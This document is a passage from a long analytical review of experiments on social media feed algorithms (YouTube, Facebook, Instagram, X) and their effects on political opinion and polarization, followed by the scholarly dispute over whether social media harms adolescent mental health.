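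The method shows that, after 2019, YouTube did not push people beyond their own tastes, but it does not measure how much YouTube helped them satisfy those tastes. Suppose a sidebar lists 20 videos, 5 of them far-right. An account that picks at random will watch far-right videos a quarter of the time, while a person who always picks them will watch nothing else. The formula reasonably attributes the difference to the person's preference, but without the sidebar that person would have had to search for each video. This kind of help was common. Chen and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the recommendations beside extremist videos led to more extremist videos. After 2019, then, there is good evidence of filter bubbles for the few people who already watched such channels, but little evidence of rabbit holes for anyone else.

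### Whether slanted recommendations change minds

None of these studies measured whether the videos changed anyone's opinions. Liu and colleagues did, in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and started each person on one video. In the first three experiments, people then chose up to four more from lists of four. Half the people got balanced lists, with two videos from each side, and the other half got lists in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. The slanted lists let the researchers test a system more slanted than the one YouTube was running by then.

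The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than they did with balanced lists, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. The only clear effects on policy views came from one of the minimum wage experiments, in which two groups became slightly more conservative. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives shifted by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05. A fourth experiment assigned people to watch videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the four experiments together produced only minimal shifts.

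Participants were still open to persuasion. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a liberal one, and the difference was two or three times the smallest recommendation effect the researchers could reliably detect. The recommendations probably had a weak effect because they replaced so little of what people watched. A change of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices is between a quarter and a half of one video. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about someone who gets slanted recommendations every day for years. Liu and colleagues also caution that they can't rule out effects on small groups of especially susceptible people.

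### Three changes to Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments were a joint project between researchers from American universities and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. For three months, the team changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users and surveyed them about politics.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed. A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. For a third, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) demoted everything from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning. The third experiment had 23,377 participants and ran from 24 September to 23 December. The other two were of similar size.

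The changes to people's feeds were large. The table combines Facebook figures from Nyhan and colleagues with those in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

| Change to the feed | Political content | Untrustworthy sources | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | up 15% | up 69% | uncivil posts down 43% |
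| No reshared posts | down nearly 20% | down 31% | political news down by more than half |
| Fewer like-minded sources | slightly down | down 28% | uncivil posts down 11% |

The chronological group also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than the group that kept the ranked feed. Removing reshares reduced clicks and reactions, and left people knowing less about the news because they saw fewer reliable stories as well as fewer unreliable ones. Facebook's own staff had wanted to weaken reshares to slow the spread of false content, and this experiment suggests that doing so would have worked.

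Political attitudes did not measurably change in any of the three experiments. The researchers paid particular attention to affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues measured this and seven other attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD on all eight.

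One explanation is that Facebook users see few political posts. The average participant in the control group saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 92 in the treated group. But political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the typical user saw. At that rate, the experiment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day from people who were also exposed to politics through television, family and a presidential campaign. The treated group also compensated slightly for the change, reacting to or commenting on like-minded posts at a higher rate when they appeared.

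### What the null results leave open

Some people drew a broad conclusion from these results. The Niskanen Center's podcast with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, introduced them with the remark that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization." Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote more cautiously that they show the limits of changing feeds as a way to depolarize people, which is closer to what the experiments tested. Feed algorithms may have helped cause polarization even if changing them doesn't undo it. Nyhan and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment, which reduced like-minded content because increasing it would have been unethical. They note that an increase might do more harm than a reduction does good.

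Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had introduced emergency election measures while the experiments were running. The measures were in force for more than half of the three months, including the weeks when participants answered the post-election surveys. They worked largely by changing the ranking, so the comparison group saw less untrustworthy content than usual. This affects the finding that chronological order increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69 per cent. If the 24 per cent cut that Bagchi and colleagues attributed to the measures had lasted all three months and left chronological feeds untouched, the increase over Facebook's normal ranking would have been only about 28 per cent. The actual correction is probably smaller, because the measures started partway through the experiments.

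The objection is weaker for the results on attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, another experiment from the same project, cut content from untrustworthy sources nearly three times as much as the emergency measures did. Attitudes stayed the same, even among people who had been seeing a lot of this content. The emergency measures therefore probably did not hide a large effect of such content. But they also demoted hate speech and other material, and the experiment did not test the effect of demoting those.

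Three months is also short compared with the years that most participants had already spent on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues checked whether this mattered and found no difference between recent and long-standing users, but they say that their design cannot capture effects that build up over years. They call for longer experiments and for tests on new users. The ranked feed may also have influenced which accounts people follow, and they still follow those accounts after the ranking is switched off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found evidence of such lasting effects on X, where switching the ranking on changed some political attitudes and switching it off did not change them back.

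A more basic limit is that the experiments changed the feeds of a tiny fraction of Facebook's 231 million American users and left the rest of society as it was. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that this design leaves out any effect of ranking on what people choose to post. Facebook's own researchers had been worried about that effect after 2018, and the 2020 experiments neither support nor contradict them. The evidence that parties and publishers changed what they post is still mostly what people working for them told Facebook.

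Meta's involvement gave some readers another reason to doubt the results. Its employees helped design the experiments, wrote code for them, and supplied the software that classified users as liberal or conservative. Under the protections they had negotiated, the academics took no money from Meta, registered their analysis plans before they saw the data, and had the final say over what they published. Meta could reject a proposed experiment only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Outsiders still had to rely on Meta to apply the changes as described, and no such project could happen without Meta's cooperation. The best answer to this doubt is that Gauthier and colleagues, who worked without help from X, also found that attitudes stayed the same when people moved from a ranked feed to a chronological one.

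### Polarization before ranked feeds

Long-run trends are another reason to doubt that ranked feeds are the main cause of political hostility. Surveys measure affective polarization by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and of the other has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Facebook began ranking posts in 2009 and Twitter in 2016, so ranking can't have started the rise. Ranking could still have added to it, and an average over several decades does not show whether the gap grew faster once ranked feeds arrived.

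Polarization has followed different trends in other countries with the same platforms. Stray and colleagues note a long-term rise in several of them, while Facebook has pointed to others where polarization fell as more people joined the site. If both are right, a ranked feed alone is not enough to divide a country. It may do more damage where parties or broadcasters are already hostile to each other, but comparing national trends can't separate the feed's effect from the effects of other differences between countries.

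The American trend also shows how hard it is to detect a slow cause in a short experiment. If ranking were responsible for the entire rise of 0.6 degrees a year, three months without it would prevent an increase of about 0.15 degrees. If the gap between people's ratings of the two parties has an SD of 30 degrees, the smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect among their participants, 0.019 SD, would be about 0.6 degrees. They could therefore have detected a change to the feed that reversed a full year of growing hostility, but not one that only stopped the growth for three months.

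## 2023 to 2026: experiments that found political effects

In February 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about particular tweets, whereas the Meta experiments changed people's feeds and asked them weeks later about politics in general. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they collected two lists for each of 806 Americans: the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the lists together and asked the user questions about every tweet.

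The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt angrier but also slightly happier after reading the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected less anger, because Twitter tests its ranking partly on whether people come back. The ranked political tweets also made readers feel worse about the opposing side, by 0.17 SD.

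The researchers then asked whether users wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, users rated the ranked tweets slightly above the newest ones (0.06 SD), but they rated the ranked political tweets below the newest political ones (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed. Unlike the experiments that paid people to use their apps less, this comparison isolates the effect of the ranking. It suggests that the ranking holds people's attention partly by showing them political posts they would rather not see. Some users may have said they didn't want angry political tweets because that sounds more respectable, but they were judging real tweets from their own feeds.

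Milli and colleagues simulated ranking by what users say they want, as an alternative to engagement ranking, by picking the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of twenty or so. The new lists contained less anger and partisanship, but almost entirely because they had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own party. Attacks on the other party were about as common as under engagement ranking, and readers' feelings about the two parties were not measurably better. A version that broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one avoided most of this problem. A real platform would also have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, including more civil ones from the other side.

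In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that, among posts from accounts people followed, X's ranking tended to favour those that fitted the user's values less well, even though the system is trained on users' own behaviour. They suggest that replies are responsible. In the autumn of 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American users and had a language model label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted within those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

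People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies hardly did, since people often reply to argue. Twitter's revised 2023 formula gave a predicted reply the weight of 27 likes, so someone who kept objecting to a kind of post could receive more of it. The evidence for this is thin because Epstein and colleagues had only 961 likes, reposts and replies, about 65 of them replies.

### Switching the ranking on

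Reactions to single tweets may fade within minutes. Gauthier and colleagues looked for longer-lasting effects in an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. They asked active American users whether they already used X's ranked feed or its chronological one, then randomly assigned each person to one of the two for about seven weeks. They paid $2.50 to those who kept to the assigned feed and returned for a second survey, which 4,965 people completed.

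About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and about 3,800 had been using the ranked one. Roughly half of each group switched to the other feed, so the study could measure the effect of switching in both directions. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who didn't in each group.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
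|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans, such as inflation and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. The comparison included only about 1,200 people, so this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of 0.04 to 0.21 SD. The sample was too small to compare parties reliably, but Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all the shift.

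The test of switching the ranking off had three times as many participants as the test of switching it on, so a small sample does not explain why it found no effect. Its estimate for the same index was 0.02 SD, with a margin of about ±0.04. That is precise enough to have shown an effect if switching the ranking off had undone what switching it on did.

Seven weeks of ranking changed some people's opinions on matters in the news, but neither switch changed affective polarization (dislike of the other party) or party loyalty. The estimates for both were within 0.01 SD of zero. Wellbeing did not change either.

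### Why the effect may outlast the ranking

Some participants let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological versions of their feed. The ranked version had about 20 per cent more conservative posts than the chronological one and 3 per cent more liberal posts. It also had 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow some of the conservative activists they saw there. Posts from these activists would still appear in the chronological feed after the user turned the ranking off.

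The figures from the recorded feeds show how an experiment can miss a lasting effect of the ranking. Conservative accounts supplied about 15 per cent of the chronological feed for people who had stayed on it throughout. They supplied about 24 per cent of the chronological version for people whom the researchers had moved to the ranked feed, because of the new accounts these people followed. The ranking itself adds only about 3 points of conservative content to that. Someone who turns it off after seven weeks therefore loses about 3 points and keeps 9. A researcher who only switches the ranking off compares two groups that both have the extra 9 points, and will correctly report that removing the ranking makes little difference, but cannot measure its earlier effect from that comparison.

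These numbers are rough. The 9 points could be anything from 3 to 15. Among the 556 people in this part of the study who shared their account names, the difference in how many followed a conservative account comes to about ten people. Opinions, once formed, may also persist regardless of whom people follow.

Another possibility is that the two groups differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got the same result, but could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. A cleaner test would switch the ranking on for a group of people and, some weeks later, switch it off for half of them.

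The explanation does fit experiments in which people left a platform. Someone who deactivates an account stops seeing both the ranked feed and posts from the accounts they follow, and the 2018 experiment that took people off Facebook reduced their political polarization. If the explanation is right, a company could not undo all the effects of its ranking by restoring the old feed, because users would keep their new lists of followed accounts.

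### Whether the owner was responsible

Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, and he endorsed Trump a year later. If Musk had ordered a feed that favoured conservatives, the shift in opinion would have resulted from policy rather than drift. The experiment cannot show whether he did, because it measured the effects of the ranking and not the reasons behind it. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study from before Musk bought Twitter, which found that the ranked feed already favoured right-wing content. The tilt therefore began before he owned the company, though it may have grown since.

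A formula that rewards engagement could produce such a tilt without anyone intending it. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts drawing the most engagement on X in 2024 matched Republican users' values better than Democratic users' values. The same formula might push opinion to the left on a platform where the most popular posts came from the left. If both sides were equally popular, it might move people in both directions without changing the average.

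### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole ranking on or off changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed the position of one kind of post and left the rest of X's ranking alone. They first reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The final version is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025).

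A browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight warning signs, including support for political violence, opposition to working with the other party and dislike of its members. Posts with at least four of the signs counted as hostile, and made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people used the extension for ten days. It changed nothing for the first three days. For some participants, it then moved hostile posts far down the feed, so that they saw 91 per cent fewer. For others, it added hostile posts from their own side, so that they saw 23 per cent more. Each group had its own control group.

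People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 2 degrees and is only just statistically significant, but both are more believable because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Anger and sadness during scrolling also fell when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose when they saw more, by 4 or 5 points out of 100, but these effects did not appear in the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

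Strangely, removing nearly all the hostile posts had no larger effect than adding a quarter more. The added posts all agreed with the user's politics, which may have made them more persuasive. The margins of error are also wide enough that the true effects could differ considerably in size.

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that the effects they found equal about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. The last survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a month. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, stresses in its account that the team removed nothing from the feed, to avoid concerns about censorship. However, a post that few people scroll far enough to see is not very different from a removed one.

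The 2024 version reports no significant change in how much people used X or in how often they liked and reshared posts. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds, because the measured differences were large. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, against 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reshared 0.46 per cent, against 0.74 per cent. If those differences were real, they would be falls of 16 and 38 per cent. YouTube's engineers once worked for gains of 0.2 per cent, and a company that cared about changes that small would want a much more precise estimate before showing people fewer hostile posts.

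Several of the same researchers had already tested the idea in a laboratory, on a fixed feed. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) reports that moving such posts down reduced hostility to the other party by 0.25 SD compared with an engagement-ranked feed. Hostility did not differ measurably from that with a chronological feed, so the benefit may have come as much from dropping the engagement ranking as from screening posts for hostility.

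### Five alternative rankings

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five alternative rankings for much longer. Stray and colleagues chose two of them and held a competition for the other three, then installed them through a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings.

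Some of the new rankings used bridging, which favours posts that people on opposing sides are likely to approve of. The table shows how each ranking affected an index of affective polarization, which combines people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends in it.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
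| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
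| Add News | Adds posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Together, the five rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap between the two by 1.5 degrees. They also became slightly more trusting of people in general. The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

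The evidence for an effect this small is not overwhelming. Stray and colleagues named ten primary outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect, at least one of ten independent tests would still pass the 5 per cent threshold about 40 per cent of the time. All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, which is some support for an effect, but they are not independent because they share a control group. About 17,000 people installed the extension and only 3,739 answered the final survey, although dropout was similar in every group.

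The result is limited evidence on whether bridging works. Diverse Approval, the purest example because it selects posts that both sides would value, had no significant effect on its own. Moving constructive posts up also had no significant effect until the researchers moved toxic ones down as well. The differences between the five are too small for the experiment to rank them, so bridging may still work. Adding ordinary news worked about as well as any of the others, although it left people no better informed.

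People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, which is expected because companies have spent years tuning their rankings to hold attention. More surprisingly, people spent 19 seconds a day more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a company can't assume its ranking already strikes the best available balance between its business and the public good. The extension changed feeds only on computers, so the figures do not show what happened to time on phones.

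Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the new feeds, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. These two rankings added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, which may have crowded out posts they valued. A company that ranked by its users' satisfaction might therefore reject a feed that makes them a little less hostile.

### How active users shape everyone's feed

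All these experiments start from the posts that people had already written and made popular. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied how posts become popular in the first place. In their model, readers arrive one at a time, click on one article in a ranked list, and may like or share it. Each click raises the article's place in the list for later readers by

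popularity gained = (1 + η) × (1 − λ)

where η is the extra reward for a like or share, and applies only if the reader gives one. λ is the degree of personalization, and applies only to the lists shown to readers in other political groups. With λ at 0 everyone sees the same list, and with λ at 1 each group's list depends only on its own members.

The researchers first measured how 432 people behaved when the list did not change. People preferred articles from their own side, and each step up the list made an article about 9 per cent more likely to be clicked. Nearly half of those with strong views said they would share or like what they read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of everyone else.

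That last difference matters a lot when the reward for sharing is high. Suppose 20 people with strong views click on one article and 10 of them share it, while 20 moderates click on another and 7 share it. If only clicks count, the articles tie at 20 points. If each share adds 100 points (η = 100), the first article has 1,020 points and the second has 720. The first article moves up, more moderates see it near the top, and some of them click on it.

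In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, each participant's choices affected the order of the lists shown to later participants. Some saw a common list ranked by clicks alone, and others saw a personalized list with η set at 100. Left- and right-leaning readers with personalized lists clicked on strongly partisan articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often than those with the common list, and on centrist articles 15 to 20 per cent less often. The clicks of readers in the centre hardly differed between the two lists.

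Lists become more extreme because of many separate clicks and because some people are more active than others. The formula treats every article alike, and no reader sets out to make anyone else's list more extreme, which is close to what Winner meant by drift. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that Facebook's 2018 change had a similar effect, because it gave more weight to comments and shares and to people's own circles.

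Their experiment exaggerates real conditions, though. Its reward of 100 is more than three times what Facebook gave a significant comment. Participants only said what they would like or share. The researchers tested personalization and the reward together, so only their simulations separate the two, and in those personalization did more than the reward to divide left and right. The researchers also measured what people clicked on, but not what they came to believe.

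### Why the results differ from the earlier ones

The results of the Meta experiments and the later ones are more consistent than their headlines suggest. In both, long-standing users of a ranked feed who switched to a chronological one kept the same political attitudes. The new finding comes from turning ranking on for people who had been using a feed without it, which the Meta researchers did not do.

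X is also more political than Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of the posts in their participants' feeds as political, compared with about 7 per cent of what the typical Facebook user saw in 2020. The two projects defined politics differently, but hardly by enough to explain so large a gap. When politics fills half the feed, a change to the ranking can affect many more political posts.

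The results also differ partly because the experiments measured different outcomes. Many Americans have settled feelings about the parties, and switching on X's ranking did not change how warmly users felt about them. Opinions about a new criminal case or a foreign leader are probably easier to change.

None of this explains why Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues did change affective polarization, since they too altered feeds for people who had used ranking for years. The difference is probably that they targeted hostile posts or added better ones, while a chronological feed is a less targeted change. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased posts from untrustworthy sources, and these effects may have cancelled out. Reducing posts from like-minded sources removed far fewer uncivil posts than the chronological feed did.

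The effects are small. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's 0.027 SD is within the range of the estimates that the Meta researchers reported as null. But the experiment on like-minded sources was sensitive enough to detect a change of that size in affective polarization and did not find one, so precision alone can't explain the difference in results.

None of the field experiments changed the feed for everyone at once. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated such a change. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for all users. In every simulated month, users spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more. Experiments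 on individuals can't detect a change in audience overlap because it is a property of the whole network.

The model reproduces the real changes in audience overlap only moderately well. It also holds fixed what politicians and outlets post, so it leaves out the kind of adaptation by parties and publishers that Facebook's staff reported after 2018. Such adaptation could make the effect of switching every user to the chronological feed larger or smaller. The chronological feed also reduced engagement slightly. Pisani and colleagues found a change to the ranking that increased both engagement and audience mixing, but it mixed audiences only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed did.

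## 2017 to 2026: the dispute over adolescent wellbeing

Teenagers in several countries became unhappier as social media spread, and researchers disagree about whether the platforms were responsible. In the United States, the share of young people who had a major depressive episode rose fairly steadily from 2009 to 2023, and faster around the pandemic, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling in the state's lawsuit against Meta. In New Mexico, the share more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. Other measures rose less. The share of the state's high school students with persistent sadness or hopelessness was 16 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2013, and the adolescent suicide rate was 31 per cent higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013. Teenagers may have become more willing to report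 distress in surveys, but that can't explain the higher suicide rate. A psychiatrist at the University of New Mexico also testified to seeing increasing self-harm, though one clinic's caseload does not show how common self-harm is in the population.

International figures are harder to interpret. Between 2015 and 2018, the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data from PISA, an international school survey. Over a longer period, *Executive summary* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) found that young people had become much less happy in North America and Western Europe. Elsewhere, their happiness had not declined relative to adults', although social media was just as common. If social media is a main cause of the decline, something must have protected young people in the rest of the world.

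### The two sides

The psychologist Jean Twenge put the case against smartphones and social media to a wide American audience in 2017, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt later developed it in *The Anxious Generation*. Haidt's *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* dates the start of an epidemic of teenage mental illness to around 2012, in five English-speaking countries at once, as teenagers were acquiring smartphones. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, describes the proposed mechanism, in which social pressure and addictive design pull some teenagers, especially girls, into heavy use, which makes them anxious or depressed through comparison with others, perfectionism and the spread of emotions between friends. The steady American rise from 2009 is slightly awkward for this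 account, which would predict a sharper turn a few years later.

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, separate the question of whether social media is safe for adolescents now from the question of whether its arrival caused much of the rise in mental illness in the 2010s. The second is harder to answer because nobody can rerun the decade without social media. For the first, they ask readers to apply the standard of a civil court, where the side that is more likely to be right wins. They argue that wrongly calling social media unsafe would do little harm, since children would only have to wait a few years for an account, while wrongly calling it safe would harm millions.

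*The great rewiring* (2024), by Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, disputes the evidence that social media harms adolescents' wellbeing. Odgers writes that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations." Most of the data are correlations, and when social media use and mental health problems occur in sequence, Odgers thinks the problems usually come first. An analysis of 72 countries found no consistent relation between wellbeing and the spread of social media. Odgers also argues that wrongly blaming the platforms could do harm by drawing attention away from the real causes.

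Amy Orben of Cambridge and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford have likewise argued that the evidence is too weak for Haidt's conclusion. There are many other possible causes, including gun violence, poverty and isolation, which are on a list the New Mexico ruling quotes from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. In the World Happiness Report (2026), moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction six times as large as the gain associated with moving from high to low social media use. Social media could itself weaken belonging at school, though, so the two factors are not fully separate.

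The sides disagree less about what to do. Odgers wants considerable reforms to the platforms, and Orben said in the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on evidence on benefits and harms of social media* that scientists broadly agree that more needs to be done to keep children safe online.

### The quarrel over correlations

Heavy users of social media are more often depressed than light users. Haidt and Rausch cite Kelly and colleagues (2019), who studied 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Among girls the ratio was 2.65, similar to the ratio for sleeping under seven hours a night and well above the 1.22 for poverty.

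Critics usually cite figures for overall wellbeing instead. In 2022 Jeff Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and wellbeing, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Haidt and Rausch object that this measure of wellbeing combines anxiety and depression with outcomes such as social connection. When Hancock's team analyzed the outcomes separately, they found correlations of 0.18 for anxiety and 0.13 for depression. If social media makes people both more anxious and better connected, an average of the two effects can be near zero. That average is a fair measure of whether users are worse off overall, but it cannot rule out that social media makes them more anxious.

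A correlation of 0.13 and a doubling of risk can describe the same data, although the correlation sounds negligible by comparison. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 girls are heavy users, and that 20 per cent of them are depressed, compared with 10 per cent of the other 800. Heavy users have twice the risk of depression, but the correlation is only 0.12, and heavy use accounts for 1.5 per cent of the variation in who is depressed. Two-thirds of the depressed girls are not heavy users. A critic who calls social media a minor influence on depression and a parent who worries about a doubled risk could both cite these figures.

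Haidt and Rausch therefore make the stronger case about the size of the correlation, at least for girls and for depression. An analyst who is free to choose the sex, the platform and the outcome can nearly always find a larger correlation, but Haidt and Rausch say they had this group in mind from the start. Even a larger correlation does not show that use causes depression. Family trouble or poverty could raise both, and teenagers may spend more time on their phones because they are depressed.

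Recent surveys suggest that hours of use were never the best measure. *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens* (Laws, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of more than 4,000 adolescents. Comparing oneself with others online accounted for 20 to 26 per cent of the variation in symptoms of depression and two kinds of anxiety, while hostility from other people accounted for 3 to 6 per cent. The first figure is more than ten times what a correlation of 0.13 implies, but it is harder to interpret. Feeling inferior to other people is close to a symptom of depression, so some of the overlap comes from asking about nearly the same thing twice.

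### Which comes first

Researchers who question the same adolescents year after year can see whether heavy social media use precedes depression or follows it. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. They also say that the three studies Odgers cited do not show that the prediction runs only from symptoms to use.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the simplest version of each side's argument is wrong. *Study in Australia links heavy social media use* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a project that followed nearly 1,200 young people in Melbourne from age 9 to 19. Those who used social media for two or more hours a day had slightly more mental health problems a year later, and the increase was largest among girls aged 12 and 13. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) reports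 on a five-year American study of more than 11,000 adolescents. Addiction-like use and depressive symptoms reinforced each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls. The study found no such cycle for anxiety, which most versions of Haidt's argument pair with depression.

Knowing whether use or depression came first is better evidence than a single survey, but it does not establish the cause. A girl who loses her friends in September may spend October on her phone and be depressed by spring, even if the phone did nothing to cause her depression. If use and depression each increase the other, as the American study suggests, Odgers could be right about how the trouble begins for many teenagers, and Haidt about why it gets worse.

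### Rival readings of the same experiments

Randomized experiments in which some people cut down on social media avoid this problem. Two meta-analyses of such trials reached opposite conclusions. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations (SD) (range −0.018 to 0.197). He concluded that the trials undermine the causal claim. Burnell and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants and found improvements of 0.19 SD in depression, 0.28 in anxiety and 0.22 in wellbeing.

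Haidt and Rausch argue that Ferguson combined dissimilar studies. Some of the 27 did not reduce social media use, and others lasted only a day or two, so participants may have been irritable from missing their phones. In a reanalysis of Ferguson's data, breaks of under a week made people feel worse by 0.175 SD, while longer ones made them feel better by 0.156 SD. Withdrawal is a reasonable explanation, but the analysts divided the trials by length after the results were known. Ferguson's conclusion is also too strong, since the range around his estimate includes an effect as large as the one Burnell and colleagues found for depression.

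The higher estimates have a different weakness, which is that they come mostly from small trials. The trials in Burnell's analysis averaged about 170 people, or about 85 per group, so a single trial has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 SD. Small trials that find a benefit by chance are more likely to be published than those that find nothing, so the pooled figure may be too high. The two large experiments that took American adults off Facebook or Instagram before the 2018 and 2020 elections found gains of only 0.09 and about 0.05 SD, though they removed one platform rather than all of them, which may explain part of the gap.

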